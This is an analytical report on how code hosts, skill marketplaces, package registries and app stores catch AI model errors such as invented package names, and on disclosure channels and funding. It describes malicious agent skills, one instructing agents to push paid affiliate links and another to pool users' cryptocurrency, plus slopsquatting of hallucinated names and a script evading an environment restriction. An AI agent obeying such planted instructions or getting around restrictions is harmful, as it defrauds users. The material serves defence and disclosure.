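Better scanners would help, but two problems would remain. Attackers can test a skill against a public scanner and keep changing it until it passes. Some legitimate skills also look dangerous. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for handling Office documents contain a script that uses a technique common in malware, apparently to get around a restriction in the environment where Claude runs. A scanner that accepts the script's explanation will also accept an attacker's, but ignoring explanations would mean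 blocking Anthropic's skills. Trail of Bits advises organisations to keep their own approved collections and not to let agents that handle sensitive work use public marketplaces.

Attackers have also got past the scanners in practice. Between February and May 2026, when ClawHub was scanning its skills, Unit 42 found five malicious ones that anyone could still download. Two installed programs that steal information from Macs, and a third delivered similar malware in a form the scanners didn't recognise. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly described that third skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

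The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and instructed the agent to recommend products only through links that paid the skill's publisher. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Malware scanners look for harmful code, but here the harm came from agents following plain-language instructions.

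Scanning every repository for hostile instructions would be even harder for GitHub. Researchers store examples of attacks there so that others can test their defences, and Trail of Bits published its four malicious skills on GitHub for this reason. To avoid deleting such examples, a filter would have to distinguish them from real attacks, and an attacker could label an attack as an example.

### What the platforms changed

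Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and projects involved between February and May 2026, and published the replies.

| Organisation | Role | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code host | No security risk, since people may create repositories under any available name |
| ClawHub | Skill marketplace | Agreed that wrong names are a risk and was considering several changes |
| OpenClaw | Agent maker | Out of scope, because the user is trusted to decide which skills to install |
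| NanoClaw | Agent maker | No flaw, because the agent runs in isolation from the rest of the computer |
| Cline | Agent maker | Would consider warnings or other guardrails |
| Cursor | Agent maker | Not eligible for a reward |
| Google | Agent maker and developer | Passed the report to a product team, which would decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Developers | Outside the rules of their security reward programmes |

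GitHub attributed the risk to the behaviour of AI models and agents, and its position is partly reasonable. Nobody broke into anything, and the site worked as intended when the researchers opened an account and uploaded a project. But GitHub also makes Copilot, and Copilot Chat was one of the six assistants that downloaded the researchers' copy, so the company could have acted as an agent maker even if it saw no reason to act as a code host.

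OpenClaw and ClawHub belong to the same project but gave opposite answers ten days apart. OpenClaw argued that a trusted user had installed the skill, but the user had asked for a different one. ClawHub separated the agent's mistake from its own responsibilities, and pointed out that an attacker who registers a wrong name still has to get a malicious skill past its scanners. Tests that Trail of Bits published a few weeks later weaken the argument about scanners. ClawHub also said it was considering whether to reserve risky names, check new skills for names close to existing ones and make agents look up a skill before installing it.

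At least one rule has changed since the study, in which agents could install a skill by its identifier alone. The command now also includes the owner's name, according to *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw's manual for its installation commands. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* states that the server checks whether a publisher has the right to use an owner's name. If an agent gives the right owner but drops a word from the skill's identifier, no outsider can have published a skill under that owner's name, so the worst result is an error.

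The new rule helps less when an agent doesn't have the owner's name. The rule works if the agent looks the name up, but if the agent guesses, ClawHub has the same problem as GitHub, where models can seldom name the owner of a new project.

OpenClaw also checks ClawHub's verdict before it downloads a skill, and refuses any skill judged malicious. If the verdict is that the skill needs review, OpenClaw prints a link to the details and continues the installation. The link may be enough for a person at a keyboard, but an agent working alone could install the skill before anyone reads the message. OpenClaw skips the check for skills from official publishers.

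An owner's name is useful only if the marketplace enforces it. In June 2026 the security company Manifold found 23 plugins (packages of code that add features to an agent) on ClawHub with names that began with `@openclaw` or `@clawhub`. The names made the plugins look official, but unrelated accounts owned them. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub hadn't reserved those prefixes for every package already published. ClawHub hid the plugins within two days of the report, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*.

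OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes a procedure that ClawHub then added for disputed names. The rightful owner of a name files a public claim with evidence, such as the history of a GitHub project, and staff can reserve the name, transfer it, redirect it or hide what is published under it. This suits a company that finds a stranger using its brand better than it suits invented names, because a name that only models use has no rightful owner to file a claim. The publisher of the intended skill could file one, but would first have to learn that the wrong name exists.

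### Leaked keys

GitHub handles another common mistake in model-written code much better. Many programs need a secret key to use another company's service, for example to send email or process payments. Programmers should store the key separately from the code, but examples and tutorials often include it in the code for brevity, and models can learn to do the same. If the programmer uploads the code to a public repository, anyone can copy the key and use the service at the programmer's expense.

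GitHub's secret scanning works as follows:

1. A company that issues keys tells GitHub what they look like. Many keys start with the same few characters.
2. GitHub searches public repositories for text that fits the description.
3. It sends each match to the company that issued the key.
4. The company checks whether the key is real, and can cancel it or warn the customer.

GitHub can also stop an upload that contains a recognisable key before anyone else sees it, although the programmer can override the block.

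This works because the company that issued a key knows for certain whether it is real. Cancelling the key also makes every stolen copy useless, and an honest user only has to create a new one. A code host has no such test for a suspicious repository, and if it deletes an honest one by mistake, it destroys someone's work. The scheme misses ordinary passwords, which have no set format for GitHub to look for, and keys from companies that haven't told GitHub what their keys look like.

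GitHub applies the same remedy whether a person or a model wrote the key into the code, so it doesn't need to know which one did. The model's developer therefore doesn't learn of the mistake from any of these four steps. The model can write a key into the next user's program in the same way, and GitHub will apply the same remedy again.

### App stores and Grok

Apple and Google decide which apps people can install from their stores. Apple also reviews each update before releasing it, so an AI company that wants its app on iPhones needs Apple's approval every time it updates the app. GitHub has no such power over the companies whose models write the code it hosts.

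Apple and Google can use their app stores' general content rules to act against an app that generates harmful content. Apple's guidelines ban offensive and pornographic material in any app. Google's store has similar bans and also requires AI apps to let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

In January 2026, Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján asked Apple and Google to remove the social network X and Grok from their app stores. X users were sharing sexualised images of women and children that Grok had made without the subjects' consent, many of them from photographs of real people. The statement from Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, argues that the images broke the stores' own policies and that the companies had removed other apps quickly. The senators added that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claim in court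 that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly.

Apple didn't remove X or Grok and said nothing publicly about a threat to do so. In April, NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to three senators that revealed what it had done in private. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes part of the letter. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and told the developer it could remove the app unless there were further changes. Apple approved a second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

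Apple judged xAI's first fix inadequate, and xAI came back with another, which is good evidence that a store can get a developer to do more than the developer first offered. The evidence that Apple's threat was the main cause is weaker, because xAI was also facing pressure from senators and a public scandal. The fix was also incomplete. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of changes to Grok's moderation, some of which users could easily get around.

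Apple's demand also didn't require xAI to retrain its model. A developer can satisfy a store by filtering requests or switching off a feature in the app, and the same model may still produce the images elsewhere. Grok is also available on the web, where Apple's review doesn't apply. The law can reach further than a store. In the European Union, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, has applied since 2 December 2026.

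Grok's images are a limited guide to how app stores would treat invented package names. Users deliberately asked for harmful images, and the results were easy to recognise and plainly against the stores' rules. The stores have little reason to reject an app over an invented package name, and Apple's reviewers would be unlikely to notice one.

A store could still apply this kind of pressure to some of the failures described above by writing a rule for them. For example, Cline and Copilot Chat reach many of their users through Microsoft's marketplace for code editor extensions. Microsoft, which also owns GitHub, could require every coding agent in that marketplace to confirm a repository's owner before downloading from it. A reviewer could test this by asking the agent to download a few projects newer than its model. The rule would not cover Gemini CLI or Cursor, which users install outside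 that marketplace.

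## How information about failures reaches those who can act on it

Model developers appear to have no regular way to learn which of their models' errors third parties are blocking, or how often. Registries, security companies and researchers each hold part of that information, but they mostly pass it to one another or to their own customers. The big developers' bug bounties pay for reports of security flaws but seldom for reports of ordinary wrong answers, and legal reporting duties apply to attacks and serious harm.

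### Who knows what about an invented name

When a model keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, nobody has the whole story.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the model give this name? | The developer, if it runs the model as a service |
| How often does someone try to install it? | The registry |
| Is the package now under that name malicious? | The registry or a security company, once someone has examined it |
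| What did the user want, and what went wrong? | The user, for one case |

The people who run the registry can't tell which requests began with a model. In The Register's *LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation said that attempted installs caused by models are difficult, and probably impossible, to count unless the companies behind the models become more open.

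If a developer gave PyPI a list of the package names its model invents, PyPI could check its records to see roughly how many people had tried to install each one. The count would include people who mistyped a real name or used another company's model, but it would separate the errors that people act on from those they ignore.

### Logs of failed requests

Registries' logs of failed requests are the best warning available because they show what people and agents tried to install, while querying models shows only what the models recommend.

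For the same reason, the logs would make an excellent list of targets. An attacker can easily get names, since Churilov's cost only about 50 cents each, but buying a name doesn't show whether people will install it. Andrew Nesbitt of Ecosyste.ms has heard people call the logs "toxic waste".

The logs can also expose the private package names that attackers need for dependency confusion, because a badly configured computer may request them from the public registry. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan described using such names to get into the systems of more than 35 companies. Birsan had to search leaked files and error messages for the names, which an attacker with a public log wouldn't need to do. Publishing the names in scrambled form wouldn't help much, since an attacker could scramble likely names the same way and look for matches.

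A registry can use its logs without sharing them. When someone registers a new name, the registry could check how many people had recently tried to install it, and review the package first if there were many. Some alarms would be false, for example when a project publishes its instructions before its package, or when a researcher checks which names exist, as Churilov did with 14,821 requests over two days in November 2026. The registry would need to act quickly, because requests stop failing as soon as an attacker takes the name.

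### One disclosure from start to finish

Getting warnings to the registries depends heavily on individual researchers. Churilov tried to warn them about the names that all five models invent, and planned to give them time to act before publishing anything about those names.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Churilov sent the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company |
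| 30 April | Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, and an open research archive stored a copy |
| 16 May | The first version of Churilov's paper printed ten of the names |
| 11 June | The second version printed more |
| 23 July | Churilov noticed the mistake and told Socket |
| 26 July | Someone made a public copy of the repository, including the list |
| August | Churilov deleted the list from the current files, but it remained in the repository's history and in the archive |
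| 7 November | Churilov erased it from the history, restricted access to the archived files and told PyPI about the leak |

npm is missing from the first row because Churilov found no suitable way to reach it. Its security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outside, and its support site sent reports about the registry to a bug-bounty programme that wasn't designed for academic research. Socket reviewed the npm names instead. It can warn its own customers about a package, but it doesn't run npm and so can't prohibit a name there.

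PyPI learned of the leak 107 days after Churilov discovered it. Had it known earlier, it could have used that time to prohibit the 41 Python names that were still open to registration. It may have prohibited them anyway, but outsiders can't check.

In November, more than six months after PyPI and Socket received the list, Churilov still described only a plan to share each model's results with its developer. The developers could have found the names themselves at little cost, since the queries came to $11 for DeepSeek V3.2 and $427 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

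### Did the leak help attackers?

About 1% of both the published and the unpublished names were registered while the list was public, but more models invent the published names. Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the 104 published names with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models invent. These were the closest match available because nearly as many models invent them. The main comparison used only names that had a counterpart of similar length and frequency in the other group.

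| Group | Names compared | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 87 | 0 |
| Unpublished | 101 | 2 |

The published names did 2.0 percentage points better, but two registrations are too few to support a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a decrease of 6.9 points to an increase of 2.5 points.

The upper limit of 2.5 points makes the result look more precise than it is. At a rate of 1%, Churilov could expect roughly one registration among 87 names. If publication had tripled the rate, the expected number would have been only two or three, and finding none would not have been very surprising. The limit also depends partly on chance, since it would have been about 4 points if nobody had registered the two unpublished names. The study could reliably detect only a rise in registrations of roughly tenfold or more.

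Few people may have seen the list, either. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository. Names printed in the paper were easier to find, and the only published name that anyone registered was one of the 13 printed there, but one case isn't enough to tell whether printing a name makes it more likely to be registered. That name isn't among the 87 because it had no counterpart of similar length and frequency.

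The experiment therefore gives some support for publishing lists of names that models invent, once the registries have had time to block them. An attacker can make such a list cheaply, while application makers and other researchers could use a published one to block names or check results. The experiment gives no support for publishing registries' logs, which contain information that an attacker can't get by querying models.

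Researchers can also publish only part of what they find. The latest version of Churilov's paper lists invented package names only from npm scopes that already have an owner, such as `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, because outsiders can't register names in those scopes. Unit 42 hides part of each phantom domain in its report and gives the full addresses to people who ask.

### Where reports of attacks go

Information about attacks is shared more widely than information about errors. OSV, the public vulnerability database, includes records of malicious packages collected by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Anyone can search these records with a program. Churilov used them to find which recommended names had once hosted malware.

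A developer could also check its model's answers against the database. Even if the model learned a name before the malware record appeared, an application could still look the name up before showing it to the user.

PyPI also has an interface that lets other companies' programs report malware, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The route is less formal for names that nobody has registered yet. *Slopsquatting for the common good* advises emailing PyPI's administrators about those.

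Security companies share data through groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance. Unit 42 gave its findings on phantom domains to the other members, who can use them to protect their own customers. This is a fast way to get a malicious domain into many link filters. But Unit 42 doesn't mention telling the developers of the two models it tested. Its report doesn't name the models either, so a developer who reads it can't tell whether its own model produced the addresses.

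The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI, many of them news articles. A wrong package name that only causes an error message is unlikely to make the news, so the database misses most of the repeated errors that an attacker could exploit later.

Publicity doesn't guarantee a repair. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents involving AI, mainly from that database, to find documented failures of chatbots and similar applications. In 69% of the failures they analysed, the organisation using the model did not change how it operated. It patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. These figures may miss unannounced repairs, and they describe the businesses that used the models more than the developers that trained them.

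### What bug bounties leave out

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws to a company. It is the most obvious way to reach a developer, but it generally doesn't cover a model that repeats a wrong answer.

Google's bug bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, doesn't cover hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that Google considers a reward programme the wrong way to handle problems with a model's content, though it encourages researchers to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting systems and lists only vulnerabilities as the scope of Anthropic's form.

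OpenAI accepts a wider range of reports. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty for problems that create a real risk of harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The listed categories include attacks in which hostile text takes control of a user's agent. OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside those categories if it offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*.

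A name that an attacker has already registered probably meets the condition about harm. Whether it meets the condition about remediation depends on the fix requested. OpenAI could block a single name in a day, but it has no discrete step that would stop a model from inventing names in general. Companies may often reject such reports, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all ruled Spira and colleagues' findings on repositories and skills out of scope.

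Developers have a good reason not to pay for invented names, because anyone can produce thousands of them. A reward of one dollar per name would have nearly doubled the money Churilov spent. But that isn't a reason to refuse the same list when it's free.

### One report for many recipients

Someone willing to report a failure still faces a lot of paperwork. Churilov's 104 shared names concern two registries and four developers, each with its own procedure. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms have 7 to 53 fields and use different categories for the same problem. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports.

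Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher who tells only one company about a shared name therefore leaves the other companies' users exposed.

An earlier paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed three remedies: a standard report for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. It is an open-source reporting form that works as follows:

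1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the form sends people elsewhere to report.
2. The form shows the fields that fit those answers. Six are compulsory, and a thorough report can have up to 30.
3. It produces a report that both people and programs can read, and the reporter can simply download it.
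4. If the reporter agrees, it sends the report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

The form accepts every kind of flaw, including those that haven't hurt anyone yet, so an invented name would qualify. This makes the form a better fit than any bounty. The researchers developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports made with it. But nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and a developer that receives a report can still decide the problem is out of scope.

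The form also works better for people than for registries. To fix a flaw, a developer wants to know which model and version produced it and whether the user reached the model through a website, another company's product or the developer's own programming interface. A researcher who ran the model can say, but a registry that receives only a request for a missing package can't. A registry also has thousands of names to report, with numbers that change every day, so it would need to send a regular feed of data instead of filling in a form.

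### What governments collect

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Such centres let companies in an industry exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry, and it would probably handle vulnerabilities in AI models as well as malware and phishing.

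Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said a draft memo was still going through the government and gave no date for creating the centre. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports from the same event that talks with industry were continuing. CISA's role has since become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, writes that the agency has been absent from public discussions of the new task force, and that experts fear its absence will make it harder to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

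The government moved faster on software vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that had already begun to take in reports of them. It exists because AI models now find flaws in software faster than people can sort and repair them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes them on through the system CISA already uses to notify software makers.

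Gold Eagle is a poor fit for errors that models make themselves. It is meant to get reports of software flaws to whoever can patch them, but a package that a model invents has no code to patch until an attacker uploads some. Gold Eagle could help after that if someone reported the malicious package as a vulnerability, although registries already have quicker ways to deal with malware.

Companies that share information also worry about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some liability, and from antitrust claims, when they exchange information about cyber threats. The antitrust protection could matter if rival developers wanted to pool their models' invented names, though it isn't clear that a name counts as a threat before an attacker has used it. The law's future is also uncertain. Wiley gave its expiry date as 30 September 2026, and EconoTimes'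 *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) still described it as close to expiring in mid-November. The task force was then discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Those reports, too, would leave out a model's ordinary mistakes.

European law's reporting duties probably don't cover a repeated error by itself. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an example of mandatory incident reporting, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general coding assistant wouldn't normally count. The duty also begins with a serious incident, so a model could recommend a missing package thousands of times without anyone having to report it. The Act's separate rule for developers of the most powerful general-purpose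 models also concerns serious incidents.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because it requires makers of software products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. If an attacker registered a name that a coding agent kept installing, the agent arguably had such a vulnerability. The agent's maker could reply that the agent worked as designed and that the fault lay in the malicious package. Until someone registers the name, there is no attack to report.

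### The report that nobody sends

None of these channels tells a developer how often third parties catch its model's mistakes, and neither does GitHub's secret scanning. A useful report on invented package names would be short:

- the name, and when people first tried to install it
- the number of attempts each week
- whether the registry has blocked the name, left it open or found malware under it

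Developers can test for themselves which names their models invent, but they need this information to decide which errors matter most. A name that a model gives once in a thousand answers might account for more attempted installs than one it gives ten times as often, if the rarer name comes up in response to a question that many programmers ask. If a developer uses the registry's list in training, the malware findings would also help protect that developer against oracle poisoning.

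Developers could also use the weekly numbers to check whether a repair worked. If attempts to install a name fell by half the week after a developer released a corrected model, the correction probably reached users. If the number of attempts hardly changed, people might be getting the name from other companies' models, old copies of the model or instructions already published.

The registry could keep its logs private by having developers submit the names their models invent and returning a count for each. A developer would see nothing about names it hadn't submitted, including those of most private packages. The registry would have to limit the service to developers it had checked, or attackers could submit their own lists and learn which names were worth registering.

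The same arrangement could work for web addresses. Site owners can see which missing pages people request, and operators of link filters can see which malicious domains they block. It would be harder to organise, because millions of separate owners hold the records, whereas two registries, PyPI and npm, cover most of the packages that Python and JavaScript programmers install. The registries are therefore the natural places to start, but npm would first have to give outsiders a way to contact it.

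## What the outside defences cost and who pays

Package names invented by AI models probably add very little to PyPI's computing bill. Staff time is the larger expense, but nobody has measured how much of it staff spend on these names. Donors, who now include several AI developers, pay for most of PyPI's work, but no developer is known to pay according to how often its models fail.

### What a registry has to pay for

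PyPI (2026) reports that it answers about 13 billion requests a day and sends out about 10 petabytes of packages. The delivery company Fastly keeps copies of the packages on its servers and handles all but about one request in 70. The rest go to machines that PyPI runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Both companies donate these services. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026) put the value of Fastly's donation at about $4.5 million a year.

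PyPI has a tiny staff for a service of its size. The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees handles feature development, security reports and daily maintenance, and one more employee answers support requests. The Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs PyPI, had one person working full time on infrastructure in August 2026.

OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a statement by a dozen organisations that run or support registries, estimates that public registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026. Running them costs millions of dollars a year. The statement lists ten kinds of work, from keeping the service online to complying with new laws, and says that no registry does all of them in depth. Package names invented by AI models mostly add to the work of deciding who may use a name and finding malicious packages.

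### Separating model errors from AI traffic

The May 2026 statement followed a joint letter of September 2025, which the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) reproduces. Its eight signatories complain that a few donors carry most of the cost while most large commercial users contribute nothing. They also say that many companies' automated systems download the same packages repeatedly instead of keeping a copy, and that AI, including agents, is making this waste worse. The letter doesn't mention invented names.

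PyPI's bills have grown with its traffic. Its use of AWS grew by 25% over eight years, and then by 69% between July 2025 and July 2026. PyPI attributes part of the increase to agents that install packages and to automated tests of the projects they create, but gives no figure for either. This growth will probably continue. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* that OpenSSF expects software flaws discovered by AI to lead to three to five times as many new releases.

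These costs come from AI working as intended, such as agents installing real packages from PyPI. A request for a nonexistent package adds almost no traffic, because PyPI sends back a short error instead of a file. If Fastly's $4.5 million covers a year of requests at the current rate, a million requests cost about 95 cents, and a million failed installs a day would cost about $350 a year. Failed requests may cost more than average, since Fastly may have to pass them on to PyPI's own machines, but even at ten times the price they would cost about $3,500 a year.

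Crawlers also use third parties' resources, whether or not a model's answers are wrong. The Python Wiki is being archived partly because most of the resources it needs go to serving bots, crawlers and AI companies, according to the notice on its *Cloud PyPI* page.

Malware is harder to divide up. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, according to PyPI (2025), or about 170 a month. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for April 8, 2026* (2026) give 298 for March, and the June minutes give about 306 for May. (The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Oct. 22, 2025* (2025) give only 112 for September 2025, so a comparison that starts there exaggerates the growth.)

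These totals don't separate invented names from misspellings, stolen accounts and other methods. The two high-profile attacks in the April minutes were on `litellm` and `telnyx`, both legitimate packages that attackers had taken over. Churilov's data also suggest that invented names are a small part of the problem so far. People registered only 25 of the invented names in Churilov's sample in six months on PyPI and npm together, while at the 2026 rate PyPI alone would have received about 1,800 malware reports in that time. But attackers may have used invented names outside the sample.

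PyPI could get a better estimate by asking several models for packages that do what each malicious package claimed to do, and checking whether they suggest its name. At Churilov's prices, asking five models ten questions about each of 250 packages would cost about $73 a month. PyPI would have to run the test soon after each attack, before new models could learn the name from reports about it.

| Cost | Main causes | Part due to model errors |
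|---|---|---|
| Data and servers | Installs by people, automated tests and agents | Almost none |
| Malware response | Stolen accounts, misspelled names, invented names | Unknown, probably small so far |
| Disputes over names | People who want a name that is taken or blocked | Unknown, and would grow with a blocklist |
| Reports of software flaws | AI tools that find real flaws or make them up | Only the made-up reports |

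### Staff time and false alarms

Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, leads the response to malware. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) describes him as the only full-time safety employee, helped by a handful of volunteers. AWS provided $144,000 in 2023 to create the post. If that pays for one year, and Fiedler did nothing except answer 3,600 malware reports, each report would cost about $40. He also builds PyPI's defences, so the salary cost per report should be lower.

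Relying so heavily on one person also causes delays. Fiedler spent much of May 2026 at conferences, and about 80 reports were still waiting at the end of the month. Automation limited the harm. PyPI now automatically quarantines a package when trusted outsiders report it, and it did this for 173 of the 233 packages reported in May, usually with no delay. Half of the packages were available for about 1.3 hours or less before PyPI acted, but the slowest tenth stayed up for about 66 hours or longer, compared with 20 hours in March.

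PyPI can also quarantine a legitimate project by mistake. The June minutes record no errors among 209 reports from trusted observers, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 1.4%, or three mistakes a month. Reports from a single observer were wrong about 7% of the time.

Automatically scanning every upload could create more work than it saves. People published more than 3.9 million files on PyPI in 2025. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless files would have raised about 3,900 false alarms, nearly twice the number of malware reports that year. Someone would have to examine each one, or PyPI would have to let the scanner block uploads without human review.

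Blocking invented names would create far less work. A block on all of Churilov's names would have turned away at most 48 honest registrants a year. PyPI handled more than 500 requests about the ownership of project names in 2025, so that load would have grown by less than a tenth even if all 48 had appealed.

### What checking costs elsewhere

Other institutions spend much more time on each invented item. In a discussion at the PyCon US conference in May 2026, open-source maintainers estimated that security reports used to take about 20% of their time on a project and now take "almost all" of it, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026). Many of the reports people write with language models are duplicates or very poor. The estimate comes from a handful of people, and some of the extra work is useful because valid reports have increased too.

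The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. He hoped that without a reward, fewer people would send in whatever a model had produced.

Librarians have to search for books and documents that models made up. The Library of Virginia estimated in late 2025 that about 15% of the reference questions it received by email came from ChatGPT, and some of these cited works that don't exist. Proving that a unique historical record doesn't exist can take a long time, whereas looking up a package name in a registry immediately shows whether the package is there.

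Courts can at least fine the person responsible for the filing. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented in a case against the airline Avianca. The fine went to the court, not to Avianca's lawyers, who had also spent time looking for the decisions. By 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 such cases.

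PyPI can't use either remedy. It pays no reward that it could withdraw, and it can't tell which failed installs began with a model.

### Who pays now

PyPI depends on donated services and grants. AWS credits cover nearly all of the Python Software Foundation's AWS bill, but AWS renews them one year at a time. If a sponsor pulled out, PyPI would have to make an emergency move to another provider or pay tens of thousands of dollars a month. The foundation can't easily raise that much from the public, since its year-end appeal, *PSF Fundraiser campaign for 2026* (2026), has a goal of $167,000.

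Other registries are funded differently. According to the blog dri.es, a private company runs Packagist, the main PHP registry, and subsidises it with a paid product. GitHub supports npm, so GitHub's owner, Microsoft, already bears some of the cost when its own Copilot or another company's model invents an npm package name.

Two of the foundation's security posts depend on money from Alpha-Omega, a security fund within the Linux Foundation. One of them is held by Fiedler, who removes malware from PyPI. Alpha-Omega's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026), so developers of leading models already help pay for that work.

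They made several other contributions to open-source software in 2026:

| Month | Contributor | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | $1.5 million over two years | Python security and the foundation's general work |
| March | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million in total | Helping maintainers deal with security findings, many of them from AI |
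| June | OpenAI | $600,000, including a membership fee | Maintainers and projects of the Rust language |
| June | OpenAI | AI tools and expert review | Finding and repairing flaws in open-source software |
| June | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others | Founding commitments | Coordinating repairs of software flaws |

Anthropic's $1.5 million gift comes closest to paying for a defence against invented names. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*, it will help fund tools that review every package on upload, whereas current checks mostly begin after someone reports a problem. The Python Software Foundation also plans to build a collection of known malware to help design the tools. Reviewing uploads could catch malware under an invented name before any model sends a user to it. However, the foundation told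 its members that the money would also support the Python language, community grants and the running of PyPI, so the part for reviewing uploads may be much smaller than $1.5 million.

Most of the other money goes towards addressing flaws in existing software. The Rust Foundation (2026) describes OpenAI's $600,000 as support for maintainers and technical priorities. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the June programme of tools and review, offers maintainers help with flaws that AI finds. Akrites, the last project in the table, coordinates similar repairs (Linux Foundation, 2026). Patch the Planet also covered an audit of the Python website and release tools, but not PyPI, for the Python Software Foundation.

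NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, may pay for more relevant work. The June minutes describe it as "potentially willing" to fund engineering on PyPI, after talks that covered reserved namespaces for organisations. These namespaces would protect some invented names. At the time, the foundation hoped to start on a contract in late summer.

### A share of the bill or a gift?

Anthropic's $1.5 million gift could count as payment towards a cost that its own models help create. Claude models invent package names too, and the gift helps pay for checking what attackers upload under those names. At $750,000 a year, it would fund about five posts at the price AWS paid for Fiedler's in 2023.

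But developers don't contribute in proportion to their models' error rates. The two Claude models had the lowest rates of invented package names in Churilov's test, yet Anthropic made the large gift to Python. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, and OpenAI gave its $600,000 to Rust. DeepSeek, whose model had the second-highest rate, isn't among the contributors in the table. Anthropic would also have given the same amount if Claude had invented twice as many names.

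The donors had other reasons to give. In its announcement, the Python Software Foundation described Anthropic's gift as protection against software supply-chain attacks, which threaten any company that uses Python. Willison (2026), a member of the foundation's board, welcomed the gift especially because the foundation had withdrawn from a US government grant application the previous October. OpenAI's membership of the Rust Foundation came with a board seat.

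The evidence therefore suggests that the money is more like a donation than payment of a debt. It may prevent some harm, but anyone who installs malware on a model's advice still bears the loss unless a court orders compensation.

### Who is left out when protection is for sale

Security companies recover their costs by selling protection, which leaves out people and organisations that can't afford it. Credit unions and regional banks, whose web addresses models get wrong more often, also tend to have less money than global companies for monitoring services or for buying the domains that models invent.

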